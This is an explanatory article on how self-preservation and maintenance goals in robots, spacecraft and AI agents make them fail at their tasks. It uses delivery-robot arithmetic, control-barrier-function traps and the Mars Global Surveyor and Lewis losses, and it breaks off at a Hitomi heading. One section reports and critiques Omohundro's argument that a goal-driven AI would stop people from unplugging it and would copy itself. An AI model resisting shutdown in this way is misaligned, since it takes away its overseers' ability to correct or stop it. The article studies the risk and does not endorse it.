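# How self-preservation and maintenance goals make autonomous machines fail at their tasks

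## What is a self-preservation or maintenance goal in a machine?

A self-preservation or maintenance goal is anything in an autonomous machine's design that makes it act to keep itself working, whether by staying powered, avoiding damage, restarting after a fault or repairing a broken part. The machine has this goal in addition to the task people built it to do. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot has the task of carrying parcels from a depot to houses in a town. It also has a rule that sends it to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20%. The rule usually helps with the task, because a robot with a flat battery can't deliver anything, but it can also send the robot away from a customer's gate with the parcel still aboard. Spacecraft, driverless cars, large computing services and agents built on language models can all have goals of this sort, and can all fail to complete work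 because of them.

A protective response is an action that a machine takes by itself to preserve or restore itself. Examples include shutting down, restarting, and the robot's response to a low battery. The condition that sets off the response is its trigger, which for the robot is a battery reading under 20%.

Saying that the robot has the goal of staying charged means that it regularly acts in ways that keep it charged. It doesn't imply that the robot feels or wishes anything. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, asks whether an advanced AI agent would, or even should, have a "fear of death", and how that ought to relate to sensible forms of self-preservation. An engineer can decide how the delivery robot should look after its battery without answering the question about fear, because the 20% rule is only a comparison between two numbers.

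### Why designers want such goals

Distance is the plainest reason for a spacecraft to protect itself. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, which covers practice at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives an example from Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn. If a valve failed to close after Cassini pressurized its tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before engineers received the first abnormal reading. Cassini's signals took well over an hour to reach Earth, and any command sent in response would take as long again to travel back.

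Slower faults can be just as final. If the propellant freezes, the craft cannot manoeuvre and drifts out of line with Earth, which cuts off communication in both directions. Engineers then cannot send a remedy even if they know one. A distant or unattended machine with no protective responses is therefore lost at its first serious fault. Protective responses also save money. Morgan points out that watching a probe continuously from the ground would tie up expensive antenna time and need staff around the clock.

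Morgan's guideline at JPL is to put a protective response on board only when a response from the ground isn't feasible or practical, or when something must happen within a set time. People handle the rest, including diagnosis and the return to normal work. The delivery robot is a milder case because a technician can drive out to it, but if it stops working on a crossing at night, it has nobody beside it either.

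### Four ways a goal gets into a machine

The oldest way is a fixed rule, and the simplest is the watchdog, a timer that restarts a computer if the software stops resetting the timer. Suppose the delivery robot's timer counts down from two seconds. Working software resets it on every pass through its main loop, many times a second. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and a circuit restarts the computer. Engineers set such intervals anywhere from about ten milliseconds to a minute or more. Careful engineers also make the software test itself before each reset, because one part of a program can hang while another keeps resetting the timer. The circuit has no input for what the robot is doing, so it restarts the computer whether the robot is in the depot or in the middle of the road.

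Safe mode is a more elaborate fixed rule. A spacecraft in safe mode stops its mission work, maintains power, temperature and radio contact, and waits for instructions. In the designs that Morgan describes, a small program called a monitor compares one measurement, such as a voltage, with a threshold. It may also count consecutive readings beyond the threshold and request a response only when the count is high enough, so that a brief fluctuation does not trigger one. JPL calls this counter a persistence filter. The safe-mode response then turns off everything inessential, turns the craft to an orientation in which it will neither overheat nor freeze, switches to a low-gain antenna, sets up the radio links and ends any running command sequence.

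Safe mode needs a working computer, so a simpler system has to act first if the power fails. Morgan describes the response to a short circuit in one of Cassini's three generators. The power system isolates all three, disconnects nonessential equipment, steadies the voltage and turns the necessary equipment back on, including the main computer. The computer then reconnects the two working generators before running safe mode.

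Cassini also had a countdown that worked like a watchdog timer, but people reset it. Every command from Earth set it back to its starting value, usually several days. If it reached zero, the software was programmed to treat the craft as unable to receive commands, run safe mode, and wait 15 hours for a command. After that it began swapping radio units, with pauses of five to seven hours, and repeated the cycle until a command arrived. The craft's receiver may not be the problem, however. Morgan lists faults in the ground antennas among the possible reasons for silence, and swapping radio units on the craft cannot fix those.

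The delivery robot's 20% rule belongs to a different family, in which the goal competes with the task by priority or threshold. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues describe a robot built from stacked control programs called behaviours. Each behaviour may propose an action on every cycle, and the robot can, for example, carry out only the highest-priority proposal. On the delivery robot, "deliver" would always propose an action, while "recharge" would propose nothing when the battery is above 20% and take priority when it is below. Arbitration is the rule a machine uses to choose which of its goals controls it at a given moment, and a poor rule can leave the machine stuck between the two. Lussier and colleagues considered stacked behaviours good enough for toy robots but not for complex critical systems. However, a ranking with a threshold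 fits into almost any design.

Nobody needs to write a threshold at all if the robot works out its actions by optimising. Lussier and colleagues describe one common method, the Markov decision process, whose solution is a policy: a list that gives the best action for every state the machine can be in. "Best" depends on a score. Suppose the designers award 10 points for a delivered parcel and take away 500 for a robot stranded with a flat battery, and that turning back scores nothing. If the chance of stranding is *p*, carrying on is worth

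10(1 − *p*) − 500*p*

points on average, which is positive only while *p* stays below about 2%. The robot turns back beyond that. Cut the penalty from 500 to 50 and it carries on until the risk reaches about 17%. The designers chose two numbers for the score, and the caution came out of the arithmetic.

Instead of the penalty, they could have used a constraint, telling the machine to deliver as many parcels as possible but never plan a route that ends with less than 20% charge. Unlike the penalty, the constraint would hold no matter how many more parcels the machine could deliver by breaking it. Constraints can also be enforced outside the part of the machine that plans. Lussier and colleagues' laboratory built a checker that compares each requested action with the robot's current state and a set of rules, and rejects any request that breaks them. The checker was part of the architecture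 of Rackham, a robot tour guide at a museum in Toulouse.

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps through software tools or a robot body. Its operators can give it a goal in a sentence, such as "deliver everything today and look after your battery." That sentence contains no number or ranking, so how the model weighs the battery against the deliveries depends on how it interprets the words, and may vary from day to day. Training can also give the model a goal. If the trainers rewarded practice runs that ended with the robot back on its charger, the model might head home early even when no instruction mentions the battery. An engineer can find the 20% rule by searching the code, but has to infer a trained habit from what the robot does.

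### Fault, error and failure

When one of these goals leaves a customer without a parcel, reliability engineers have standard terms for describing what went wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

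Suppose the delivery robot's software converts battery voltage into a percentage using one table for ordinary weather and another for frost, and a programmer mistyped a figure in the frost table. The wrong figure is the fault, and it lies dormant all summer. On the first freezing morning, the software looks up that figure and stores a charge of 18% when the battery really holds 45%. The stored 18% is the error. The robot turns round and the parcel does not arrive, which is the failure. If the robot happens to be on its charger when the software computes the 18%, the error causes no failure and nobody notices. When a system does fail, its failure acts as a fault in whatever depends on it, such as the depot's afternoon schedule.

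The mistyped figure is an implementation fault, which is an error in the software or data that makes the machine depart from a correct specification. Under the specification, the robot should leave for the charger when its battery falls below 20%, but it left at 45%. The error also caused a false trip, which is a protective response that occurs when the fault it guards against is absent.

A specification fault is an error in what the machine was told to do, and it is there even if the software follows its instructions exactly. Take a warm day, a sound table and a true reading of 19%. The robot is 100 metres from the customer. Finishing the delivery would use 1% of the battery and the trip home another 6%. The robot turns round anyway, because whoever wrote the rule left out distance. The same omission can hurt in the other direction. Suppose that on a long route the trip home takes 30% of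 the battery. At 25% the robot already has too little charge to get back, yet the rule does nothing and the robot carries on with its round. When the reading at last drops below 20% the robot turns for home, and it runs flat on the way. Until it turned, the shortage of charge was a missed fault, a real fault that sets off no protective response. (Avižienis and colleagues have the same pair for failure detectors in general, under the names "false alarm" and "unsignaled failure".)

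The distinction matters in practice because the usual check compares software with its specification. That check can catch the mistyped figure but not the missing distance, since a robot that turns round at 19% passes. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people may recognise a failure of this kind only after it has happened, and that failures can be open to dispute. If the delivery company chose 20% because worn-out batteries cost it more than late parcels do, then a robot that turns back 100 metres short is providing correct service and has not failed. Someone has to state what the robot is for before anyone can call the rule faulty. A habit from training is harder to judge, because there may be no specification for it to depart from.

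### Goals that nobody put in

Designers put the watchdog, the threshold and the penalty there on purpose, but a self-preservation goal can also arise because surviving helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the best-known case that it will. He considers a system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. His example, from a conference talk he published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if somebody switches it off or destroys it, so by its own measure every future in which it is off scores very low. If it can predict the effects of its actions, it will therefore choose those that keep it running and try to stop people from unplugging it, even though no programmer wrote any code for self-protection. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so Omohundro expects this tendency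 in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He calls it a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that such systems are also likely to harden themselves against damage, store their data redundantly and make copies of themselves.

A delivery robot that plans to deliver as many parcels as possible over the coming month will keep its battery charged without a rule or penalty, because a flat battery reduces deliveries. It may manage this more sensibly than the 20% rule, for example by finishing the last 100 metres of a delivery before it heads home. But a technician who switches the robot off for an inspection also reduces deliveries, and the score does not distinguish this from a flat battery.

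A goal that arises in this way also fails differently from the 20% rule, which can work directly against the task. A robot that protects itself only to deliver more parcels will stop protecting itself whenever that would increase the count, at least if it predicts correctly. On the last delivery of its working life, for example, it would run its battery flat. Problems arise when the count leaves out something that people care about, such as being able to switch the robot off. An engineer can weaken the 20% rule by changing 20 to 15, but to weaken a derived goal she has to change the score, the period over which the robot plans or what it can do.

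People disagree about how many real machines the argument covers. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University research blog, takes Omohundro to be claiming that existing kinds of AI are goal-seeking systems whose goals always justify the means, and, as its title suggests, treats this as fantasy. In places, Omohundro's own wording is narrower and covers only sufficiently powerful systems with at least some ability to model the future effects of their actions. That excludes a watchdog circuit or a check against a 20% threshold. The chess robot is also a thought experiment, which shows what follows if a system chooses actions by their predicted outcomes over a long enough future. Only observing a given trained system can settle whether it chooses that way.

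## How can a machine get stuck between its task and its own safety?

In Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, then find it running in a huge circle around the pool. The Second of Asimov's three laws makes robots obey orders, and the Third makes them protect themselves. Something near the pool can damage Speedy. The order was casual, which left the Second Law weak, and the makers had strengthened the Third Law because Speedy was so expensive. The danger increases as Speedy approaches the pool, and at a certain distance the two laws balance, so Speedy keeps circling at that distance. The blog post *i robot part three runaround* (2012) quotes the dialogue in which the engineers work this out.

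Speedy keeps circling because the order and the danger balance at a fixed distance from the pool. Suppose the order pushes Speedy forward with a strength of 2 everywhere, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 10/*d* at *d* metres from the pool. The two are equal at 5 metres. At 4 metres the danger is stronger and Speedy backs away, and at 6 metres the order is stronger and it comes forward again. Doubling the self-protection to 20/*d* only moves the circle out to 10 metres. Similarly, when the engineers put a destructive acid in Speedy's path, it just settles on a new route. One of them finally breaks the circle by walking out into the deadly heat, because the First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm and outweighs the other two laws.

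As written, the Second Law outranks the Third, so a robot that applied the ranking strictly would have gone to the pool and taken the damage. Speedy instead weighs the laws against each other, and it circles because the Second Law is set weakly and the Third strongly. No part of Speedy is broken, and the problem is a specification fault, as defined earlier. Real machines can get stuck in the same way while all their software works as designed.

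### Standing still

The simplest way to get stuck needs only a score. Suppose each step of work earns *r* points and carries a chance *q* of damage, which the designers price at *D* points. A step of work is then worth

*r* − *qD*

on average, and standing still is worth nothing. A machine that maximises its average score will therefore stand still whenever *qD* is greater than *r*. With *r* = 1, *q* = 0.01 and *D* = 200, a step of work is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

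With these numbers, the delivery robot waits at the kerb. If the traffic thins and *q* falls below 0.5%, it crosses, and the wait was sensible. If *q* stays at 1% all day, the robot gets the same result each time it recalculates and is still waiting in the evening.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the penalty was set at 200. The break-even penalty is *r*/*q*, or 100 points, which is also what the robot would earn on average up to its first accident, since a 1% risk per step means an average of 100 steps before an accident. A penalty of 200 therefore makes one accident count for twice what the robot earns on average between accidents. That could be right if an accident might hurt a passer-by, in which case the robot is correct to stand still and the company shouldn't be sending it down that street. If the 200 only covers a repair and a few lost days, it is probably too high.

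One remedy is to penalize the machine for waiting. If it loses *c* points for each idle step, it works whenever *r* − *qD* is greater than −*c*, so in the example any penalty above 1 gets it moving. But the penalty also makes the robot accept greater risks. Without a penalty it crosses only when *q* is below 0.5%, but with a penalty of 1.5 it crosses at anything up to 1.25%, so it will sometimes drive into traffic to avoid waiting. A designer who uses a waiting penalty therefore also needs a fixed ceiling on *q* and a time limit after which the robot calls a person.

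Giving the machine more options is often better than changing its penalties and rewards. The robot stood still because its only alternative was worse. Suppose there is a quieter crossing further along, where the chance of damage per step is 0.2%, and the detour cuts the reward per step to 0.7. With the original damage penalty of 200, each step is worth 0.7 − (0.002 × 200) = 0.3, so the robot takes the detour.

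### Going back and forth

*Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (Muraven, 2017) describes how a machine can also stay busy but achieve nothing when progress towards one goal sets another back. The machine then works on the second goal, which undoes its progress on the first, so it appears to balance the two while wasting its resources.

The delivery robot gets stuck this way if its 20% rule uses the same battery level for going to the charger and for leaving it. The robot arrives at the charger with 14%, charges until the reading passes 20%, and sets off with a parcel. Driving uses about 1% per 100 metres, so the reading soon drops below 20% again and the robot turns back. It can repeat this until the depot closes.

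The remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold for leaving work and a different one for resuming it. The gap between the two determines how much the robot gets done. Suppose its customers all live on one street 600 metres from the depot. The robot uses 6% of its battery to get there and 6% to return, and it always leaves the street when the battery reading falls to 20%.

| Resumes work at | Battery used per outing | Part used on the street | Share spent on deliveries |
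|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 16% | 4% | 25% |
| 50% | 36% | 24% | 67% |
| 90% | 76% | 64% | 84% |

With a resume threshold of 26%, the robot turns back as soon as it reaches the street. A threshold of 50% gives most of the benefit, and each percent above that takes longer to charge because batteries charge more slowly as they fill. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) models a battery whose charge approaches 100% ever more slowly but never reaches it, so a robot with that battery and a resume threshold of exactly 100% would never leave its charger.

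Notomista and Egerstedt built hysteresis into their own controller by giving the goal of charging fully a weight that depends on whether the charge is rising or falling. Once a robot begins to charge, the weight is high and stays high until the battery reaches its upper limit. They simulated a robot exploring an area with and without this goal, and added up how far its commands departed from those the exploration task called for. The total was lower with the goal because the robot visited the charger less often. This result comes from one simulated task, but the arithmetic behind it is the same as in the table.

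Hysteresis is easy to apply to a battery because the charge changes slowly and depends mostly on what the robot does. It is harder to apply when the trigger depends on somebody else. Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, simulated a delivery rover pursued by a hostile drone. The rover computes a risk score from four equally weighted cues: the drone's distance, sound and speed, and the rover's own battery. As the score passes successive thresholds, the rover flees towards its delivery point, then flees in a zigzag, then heads for a refuge. After following one of these responses for a while, it recomputes the score and may return to its task.

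The researchers drew 150 random sets of starting positions and ran each with three versions of the rover: one with all the protective responses, one that could only flee, and one with none. They tested each version against two kinds of drone, a persistent one that never gave up and a cautious one that went home to save its battery, for a total of 900 simulations.

| | All responses | Fleeing only | None |
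|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent drone: parcel delivered | 116 of 150 | 138 of 150 | 138 of 150 |
| Persistent drone: rover captured | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| Cautious drone: parcel delivered | 143 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Cautious drone: rover captured | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Chiu and colleagues had expected the protected rovers to do better. Against the persistent drone, the full set of responses saved 8 of the 11 rovers captured without protection. But these responses also led to the capture of 29 rovers that had delivered their parcels when they ignored the drone. Each version started from the same positions, so unlucky starting positions can't explain the difference.

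Part of the cause was that the rover kept switching between destinations. Heading for the refuge lowered the risk score, so the rover turned back towards its delivery point, which raised the score again. In some runs this left the rover "stuck" in one part of the map while the drone closed in. The refuge also sometimes lay in the drone's direction. Fleeing avoided both problems because, in this design, it meant driving to the delivery point at twice the normal speed. Although this served both the task and the rover's safety, it produced no extra deliveries.

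Three of the four cues in the risk score are really one measurement, because the simulation calculates the drone's sound and speed from its distance. The formula that turns changes in distance into a risk also looks wrong. It is supposed to be a gradient that is larger when the drone approaches faster, but as printed it divides by the spread of the distance scores instead of the spread of the times. For a steady approach, it gives 1 if the distance score rises by 1 each second and 10 if it rises by only 0.1, so a slow approach counts as the greater danger. If the simulation code matches the printed formula, some of those trips to the refuge were responses to a miscalculated risk.

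Chiu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the study demonstrates the need for risk awareness and self-preservation. They count it as a success when a rover that escapes capture ends up further from the drone, and the protected rovers did well by that measure. The 22 missing deliveries matter more to a parcel company. An obvious thing to try is hysteresis, such as keeping the rover in its refuge until the risk has fallen well below the level at which it retreated. Chiu and colleagues didn't test this, and it might only change where the rover gets stuck if the drone never stops pursuing it.

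### Stopping at the edge of a hazard

Many robots don't switch between goals at all. The task stays in control throughout, and a separate piece of software adjusts each command just enough to keep the robot safe. A common way to do this uses a control barrier function, which is a safety measure *h* that is positive wherever the machine is safe, zero on the edge of the hazard and negative inside it. The software then enforces the rule

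d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designer picks. Far from the hazard *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may only fall slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts out safe stays safe. At every instant the software solves a small optimisation problem. Among all the commands *u* that satisfy the rule, it picks the one that makes

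‖*u* − *u*_task‖²

as small as possible, where *u*_task is the command that the task calls for. Engineers call this arrangement a safety filter. If the task's command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Now take a robot that starts at (−3, 0), in metres, with its goal at (3, 0) and a pond in between. The pond is an ellipse centred on the origin that extends 1 metre in each direction along *x* and 3 metres in each direction along *y*. A suitable safety measure is *h* = *x*² + *y*²/9 − 1. The robot can move in any direction, and its task command always points straight at the goal, with a speed equal to the remaining distance.

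With *α* = 1, the filter slows the robot well before the water. At (−2, 0) the task calls for a speed of 5 and the filter permits 0.75. At (−1.1, 0) it permits about 0.1. The robot creeps up to (−1, 0) and effectively stops. There, the task's command is (4, 0), straight into the pond. The filter permits motion backwards or sideways, but it selects the permitted command closest to (4, 0), which is to stay still.

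A gust of wind that pushes the robot a little to one side doesn't help. Near the stopping point, the edge of the pond is almost a straight line across the robot's path. If the robot is on the edge and *y* metres off centre, its squared distance from the goal is approximately

16 + (5/9)*y*².

Sliding along the edge therefore takes the robot further from its goal, and the task's command, which still points at the goal, brings it back to the middle. To escape along the edge, the robot would have to be pushed beyond (−0.375, 2.78) or (−0.375, −2.78), almost at the tips of the pond.

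With a round pond of radius 1 metre, the robot still stops at (−1, 0) if it arrives dead centre, but its squared distance from the goal along the edge is now approximately 16 − 3*y*². Any sideways push therefore moves it closer to the goal, and it keeps sliding round the pond until it gets there. Small steering errors would normally provide the push.

Adjusting *α* doesn't free the robot from the wide pond. A less cautious setting only brings it to the stuck point at (−1, 0) sooner. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the stuck points of such a filter lie on the hazard's edge, where the filter's correction directly opposes the motion the task requires. Their positions don't depend on *α* or on which formula for *h* the designer uses to describe the same hazard.

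Oddly, it does help to tell the robot that the pond is bigger than it is. Suppose the designer draws it 2 metres deep along *x* instead of 1 and leaves the width unchanged. The robot now stops at (−2, 0), and its squared distance from the goal along the drawn edge is about 25 − *y*²/9. Because the extra metre gives the pond a more rounded front, this distance falls as the robot moves sideways, so a small push frees it. The robot has less space to move in, though, and the method wouldn't work if the goal lay inside the extra metre.

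### Removing the stuck points

The pond is an invented case, but Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a widely used kind of controller has the same problem. Their controller uses a progress measure *V*, which is lowest at the goal, and a requirement that *V* fall at a certain rate, rather than a task command to stay close to. This requirement is soft, meaning that the controller may miss it and incur a penalty, but the safety rule is hard, so the controller relaxes the progress requirement when the two conflict.

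Reis and colleagues worked out every place where such a machine can come to rest. For a robot that sets its own velocity directly, the resting places on the edge of the hazard are the points where *V* and *h* have their steepest slopes along the same line. Reis and colleagues also gave a test that compares how sharply *V* and *h* curve. A positive result is enough to show that a resting place is a trap, meaning that the robot returns to it after a small push. The test gives 5/9 along the edge of the wide pond and −3 for the round pond, the same numbers as above.

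Their example shows that even a round hazard can trap a robot. The hazard has a radius of 1.5 and sits at (0, 3), with the goal at the origin. The progress measure is *V* = ½(6*x*² + *y*²), which weights sideways distance six times as heavily as distance along *y*. The robot has to move sideways to get around the hazard, but this measure counts that as lost progress. At the top of the hazard the test gives 6 − 3 = 3, so the robot gets trapped there. In their simulation this happened even when the robot started at (4, 4), well away from the hazard. With equal weights the test would give 1 − 3 = −2, and there would be no trap at that point.

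Their fix lets the controller rotate the progress measure *V* around the goal while the robot is moving. An added constraint keeps the directions in which *V* and *h* rise most steeply from lining up near the hazard. They proved that no resting places remain on the hazard's edge if the hazard is convex and the machine can push in every direction. In simulations with three different kinds of dynamics, the robot reached the goal from every starting point they tried.

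However, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, point out that Reis and colleagues only assume that some command always satisfies all the constraints together. If no such command exists at some moment, the controller has no solution to carry out. Tan and Dimarogonas offer a modification that doesn't need this assumption but achieves less. It removes every unwanted resting place away from the hazard's edge and one type on the edge, but other types can remain there. They give spacecraft docking as a case where this matters, because a craft that avoids every collision still fails its mission if it can't settle into the right orientation.

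An ordinary safety filter can't remove every stuck point when a robot moves in a plane around a bounded hazard. Mestres and colleagues showed that the number of stuck points in this case is always odd, with one more saddle than other stuck points. A robot leaves a saddle if something pushes it in the right direction. The wide pond has three stuck points, the trap at (−1, 0) and saddles at the two points near its tips. The round pond has a single saddle, which is the best possible outcome. The repair by Reis and colleagues seems to avoid this limit because its commands depend on the current rotation as well as on the robot's position.

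Recent work gets close to that best outcome through training. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) tests a controller with a safety filter on a robot that has a single round obstacle in its way. Before training, a trap on the obstacle's edge caught the robot from a whole region of starting points. After training, every plotted path reached the goal, and the pattern of paths suggests that one saddle remained. The plots cover only starts on one circle around one obstacle, so they don't show how well the method works in a cluttered room.

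A filter can also drive a machine away from its target, which is worse than stopping it. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a system that would settle at its target without a filter moves away without limit when filtered. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, study the simplest version, a system with two variables and one straight line that it must not cross. Even here, the filter can make the system oscillate or drift away forever, though the system never crosses the line.

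Which of these happens depends on the motion that remains along the line while the filter holds the system back from it. If that motion dies out, the system reaches its target from every start, whatever the value of *α*. If it grows, a saddle appears on the line and the system recovers only from some starts, and *α* affects which ones. For a system this simple, a designer can now calculate the outcome in advance. Kiss and colleagues use three-dimensional examples to show that the behaviour changes beyond the plane.

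The weakness of all these filters is that they choose the best command for the present instant. The robot at the pond needs to move a few metres further from its goal in order to reach it, and only software that looks ahead along a route can work that out. A simpler safeguard is a timer on progress. Muraven recommends that a system advancing too slowly look for a way around the obstacle before it gives up the larger goal. At the pond, a timer could hand control to a route planner after, say, ten seconds without progress.

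Barrier functions can protect a machine's battery as well as its bodywork. Notomista and Egerstedt use

*h* = (*E*_max − *E*)(*E* − *E*_min),

where *E* is the charge and the other two terms are its upper and lower limits. This is positive between the limits and zero at each of them. The difficulty is that a robot's motors don't set its charge directly. They move the robot, and its position determines whether it is charging. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore apply the barrier rule twice, the second time to a new measure that combines *h* with its rate of change, so that the robot heads for a charger before the charge reaches its limit. They also assume that the motors always draw their maximum power, which makes the robot turn back earlier than it strictly has to.

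In one experiment, seven small wheeled robots spread out to watch over an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless chargers along one side. Every battery stayed within its limits throughout, but the robots covered the area less well than robots with unlimited energy would have. Coverage improved whenever none of them needed to charge.

The guarantee covers only the battery's charge, not how much of the task the robot completes. If the delivery robot had such a filter and a customer lived beyond the range of a round trip, it would repeatedly set out, turn back in time to recharge, and never deliver the parcel.

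## How can a protective response destroy the machine it protects?

Actions meant to save three spacecraft drained the batteries or tore the craft apart: Lewis in 1997, Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 and Hitomi in 2016. Unlike a robot stuck at the edge of a pond, which is undamaged and can be fetched, these craft were lost. Investigators published detailed accounts of all three losses.

Each loss has a trigger, a response and an underlying fault. The delivery robot's underlying fault was one mistyped figure in its frost table, and its response worked properly. The spacecraft's response did not work properly, so in each case investigators also need to check the response itself for faults.

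### Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor worked for ten years, longer than any earlier craft at Mars. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traced its loss to the upkeep of its control settings. The craft had two redundant control systems, and its operators were supposed to keep their settings identical. One setting determined where the high-gain antenna, a dish with a narrow beam, would point in contingency mode, the craft's safe mode. In September 2005 the operators updated that setting on the two systems at different times and entered it with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but a later memory readout showed that the two numbers didn't match. In June 2006 the team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses.

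The misplaced data disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the antenna direction that the team had been trying to tidy up. The craft showed no sign of trouble for five months, because it used the antenna setting only in contingency mode and presumably received no command in that time to turn an array too far.

On 2 November 2006 the craft carried out a command to turn its arrays away from the Sun, a normal way to control their temperature. With the limits gone, one array drove up against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software classified the joint as stuck, although it was sound, then switched to the backup drive controller and put the craft into contingency mode. During a 13-minute contact, the operators saw a list of alarms, but the array was turning freely on the backup controller and nothing suggested immediate danger. They received no signal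 at the next contact two hours later.

The new orientation left one of the craft's two batteries in direct sunlight, and it overheated. The power software treated the hot battery as overcharged and stopped charging it early. This second false alarm recurred on every orbit. Cutting the current lets an overcharged battery cool, but the Sun was heating this one, so the response could never stop the overheating that triggered it. The other battery kept charging but could not carry a load meant for two. Both were probably flat within 12 hours.

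The operators could have intervened in that time if they had known. The craft was correctly oriented for communicating with Earth, but the corrupted setting pointed the dish elsewhere. A few hours after the first alarms, scientific equipment at a ground station recorded a faint signal that was too weak for the main receivers, but engineers found the recording only during the following week. SpaceNews reported in late November that the team had sent more than 800 command files without success. According to the board's reconstruction, the craft's batteries had by then been dead for over two weeks. The project manager, Tom Thorpe, still thought that the craft might maintain itself with one working panel, and that it had enough gas to stay in this mode for a year or two.

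A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The bad upload was one because it both triggered the protective response and disabled the radio link that people needed to correct it. The upload was an implementation fault, but the response also had specification faults. NASA noted in its press release that the response did not include making sure that the new orientation was thermally safe. The response to a joint that really had stuck might therefore also have overheated the battery, although the operators would then have had a working antenna and some hours to notice.

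### Lewis

TRW built Lewis, a small Earth-observing satellite, for NASA. It reached a temporary orbit 300 km up on 23 August 1997 and was due to climb to 523 km within a month. According to NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998), the operators recorded about twelve anomalies in the first four days. On 25 August they lost contact for two orbits, then found the craft drifting out of control with 43% of its battery charge gone. They put it into safe mode, watched it hold steady for four hours until the battery was full, and went home for the night.

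The safe mode was supposed to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help. It did so by firing thrusters to hold one axis of the craft, the *x*-axis, on the Sun. That choice of axis mattered because of a fact about spinning bodies. A rigid body has three main axes, and its moment of inertia, meaning its resistance to changes in spin, usually differs between them. Spin about the axis with the largest or the smallest moment is steady, but spin about the middle one is not. (A book held shut with a rubber band shows this if you toss it spinning about each axis in turn.) If the moments are *A* < *B* < *C* and the body turns about the middle axis at a rate Ω, a small wobble grows in proportion to e^(*λt*), where

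*λ* = Ω √[(*C* − *B*)(*B* − *A*) / (*AC*)].

For a body with moments of inertia in the ratio 3 : 4 : 5, *λ* is about 0.26Ω, and the wobble grows fivefold with every turn. Lewis's *x*-axis was its middle axis.

The instability would not have mattered if Lewis had kept itself from spinning about that axis. But the safe mode used a single gyroscope that measured rotation about only the other two axes. The designers had thought the third measurement unnecessary, presumably because a spin about the line to the Sun does not turn the panels away from it. The thrusters did not push quite equally, so their firings gradually spun the craft up about the unmeasured axis. The spin then began to cause rotation about the two measured axes, and the thrusters fired more and more to counter it.

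A second protective response then took over. To save fuel and prevent an accidental spin-up, TRW had included a cut-off that made the computer disable the thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds about any axis in any 61.4 seconds, which is less than 0.4% of the time. The main computer shut off its thrusters and handed control to the backup, where the same thing happened. With no control left, the craft swung through about 90 degrees and settled into a flat spin of two turns a minute about its axis of largest moment of inertia, which left the panels almost edge-on to the Sun.

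The cut-off on Lewis responded to a real problem, unlike the false trips on Mars Global Surveyor. The thrusters were firing too much and the craft was spinning up, which the cut-off was there to detect. But Lewis was in an unstable orientation that only the thrusters were maintaining. Leaving them on might not have saved the mission either, because they would have used fuel that Lewis needed to climb out of an orbit where air drag would soon bring it down.

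When the operators returned, the battery was about 72% discharged. By the next pass, which lasted around five minutes, it had reached 82%. They sent commands for three one-second thruster pulses to slow the spin, but in their hurry they addressed the second and third incorrectly, so the craft carried out only the first. They never regained contact, and Lewis burned up in the atmosphere on 28 September.

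TRW tested the safe mode with simulation software that, like the mode's control design, came from the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) satellites. Engineers adapted the software to Lewis, ran it for about twice the required 72 hours and saw a stable craft. But TOMS, unlike Lewis, pointed its axis of largest moment of inertia at the Sun. Its engineers had also studied uneven thrusters with a separate tool, so the simulation used for Lewis included no thruster imbalance. The simulation also assumed the final orbit, where drag disturbs a craft less than it does at 300 km. A test with real hardware lasted 100 minutes and also left out the imbalance. When engineers added the imbalance after the loss, the simulation reproduced the spin-up and loss of control.

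The safe mode also did harm before it was triggered, because the team trusted it enough to leave the craft unwatched. To save money, TRW staffed the control room with one crew, which left the craft unattended for 12 hours a day. NASA's managers learned of this only after the loss. The board blamed the project team's "unfounded reliance" on a mode that was supposed to keep the craft safe for three days without help.

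### Hitomi

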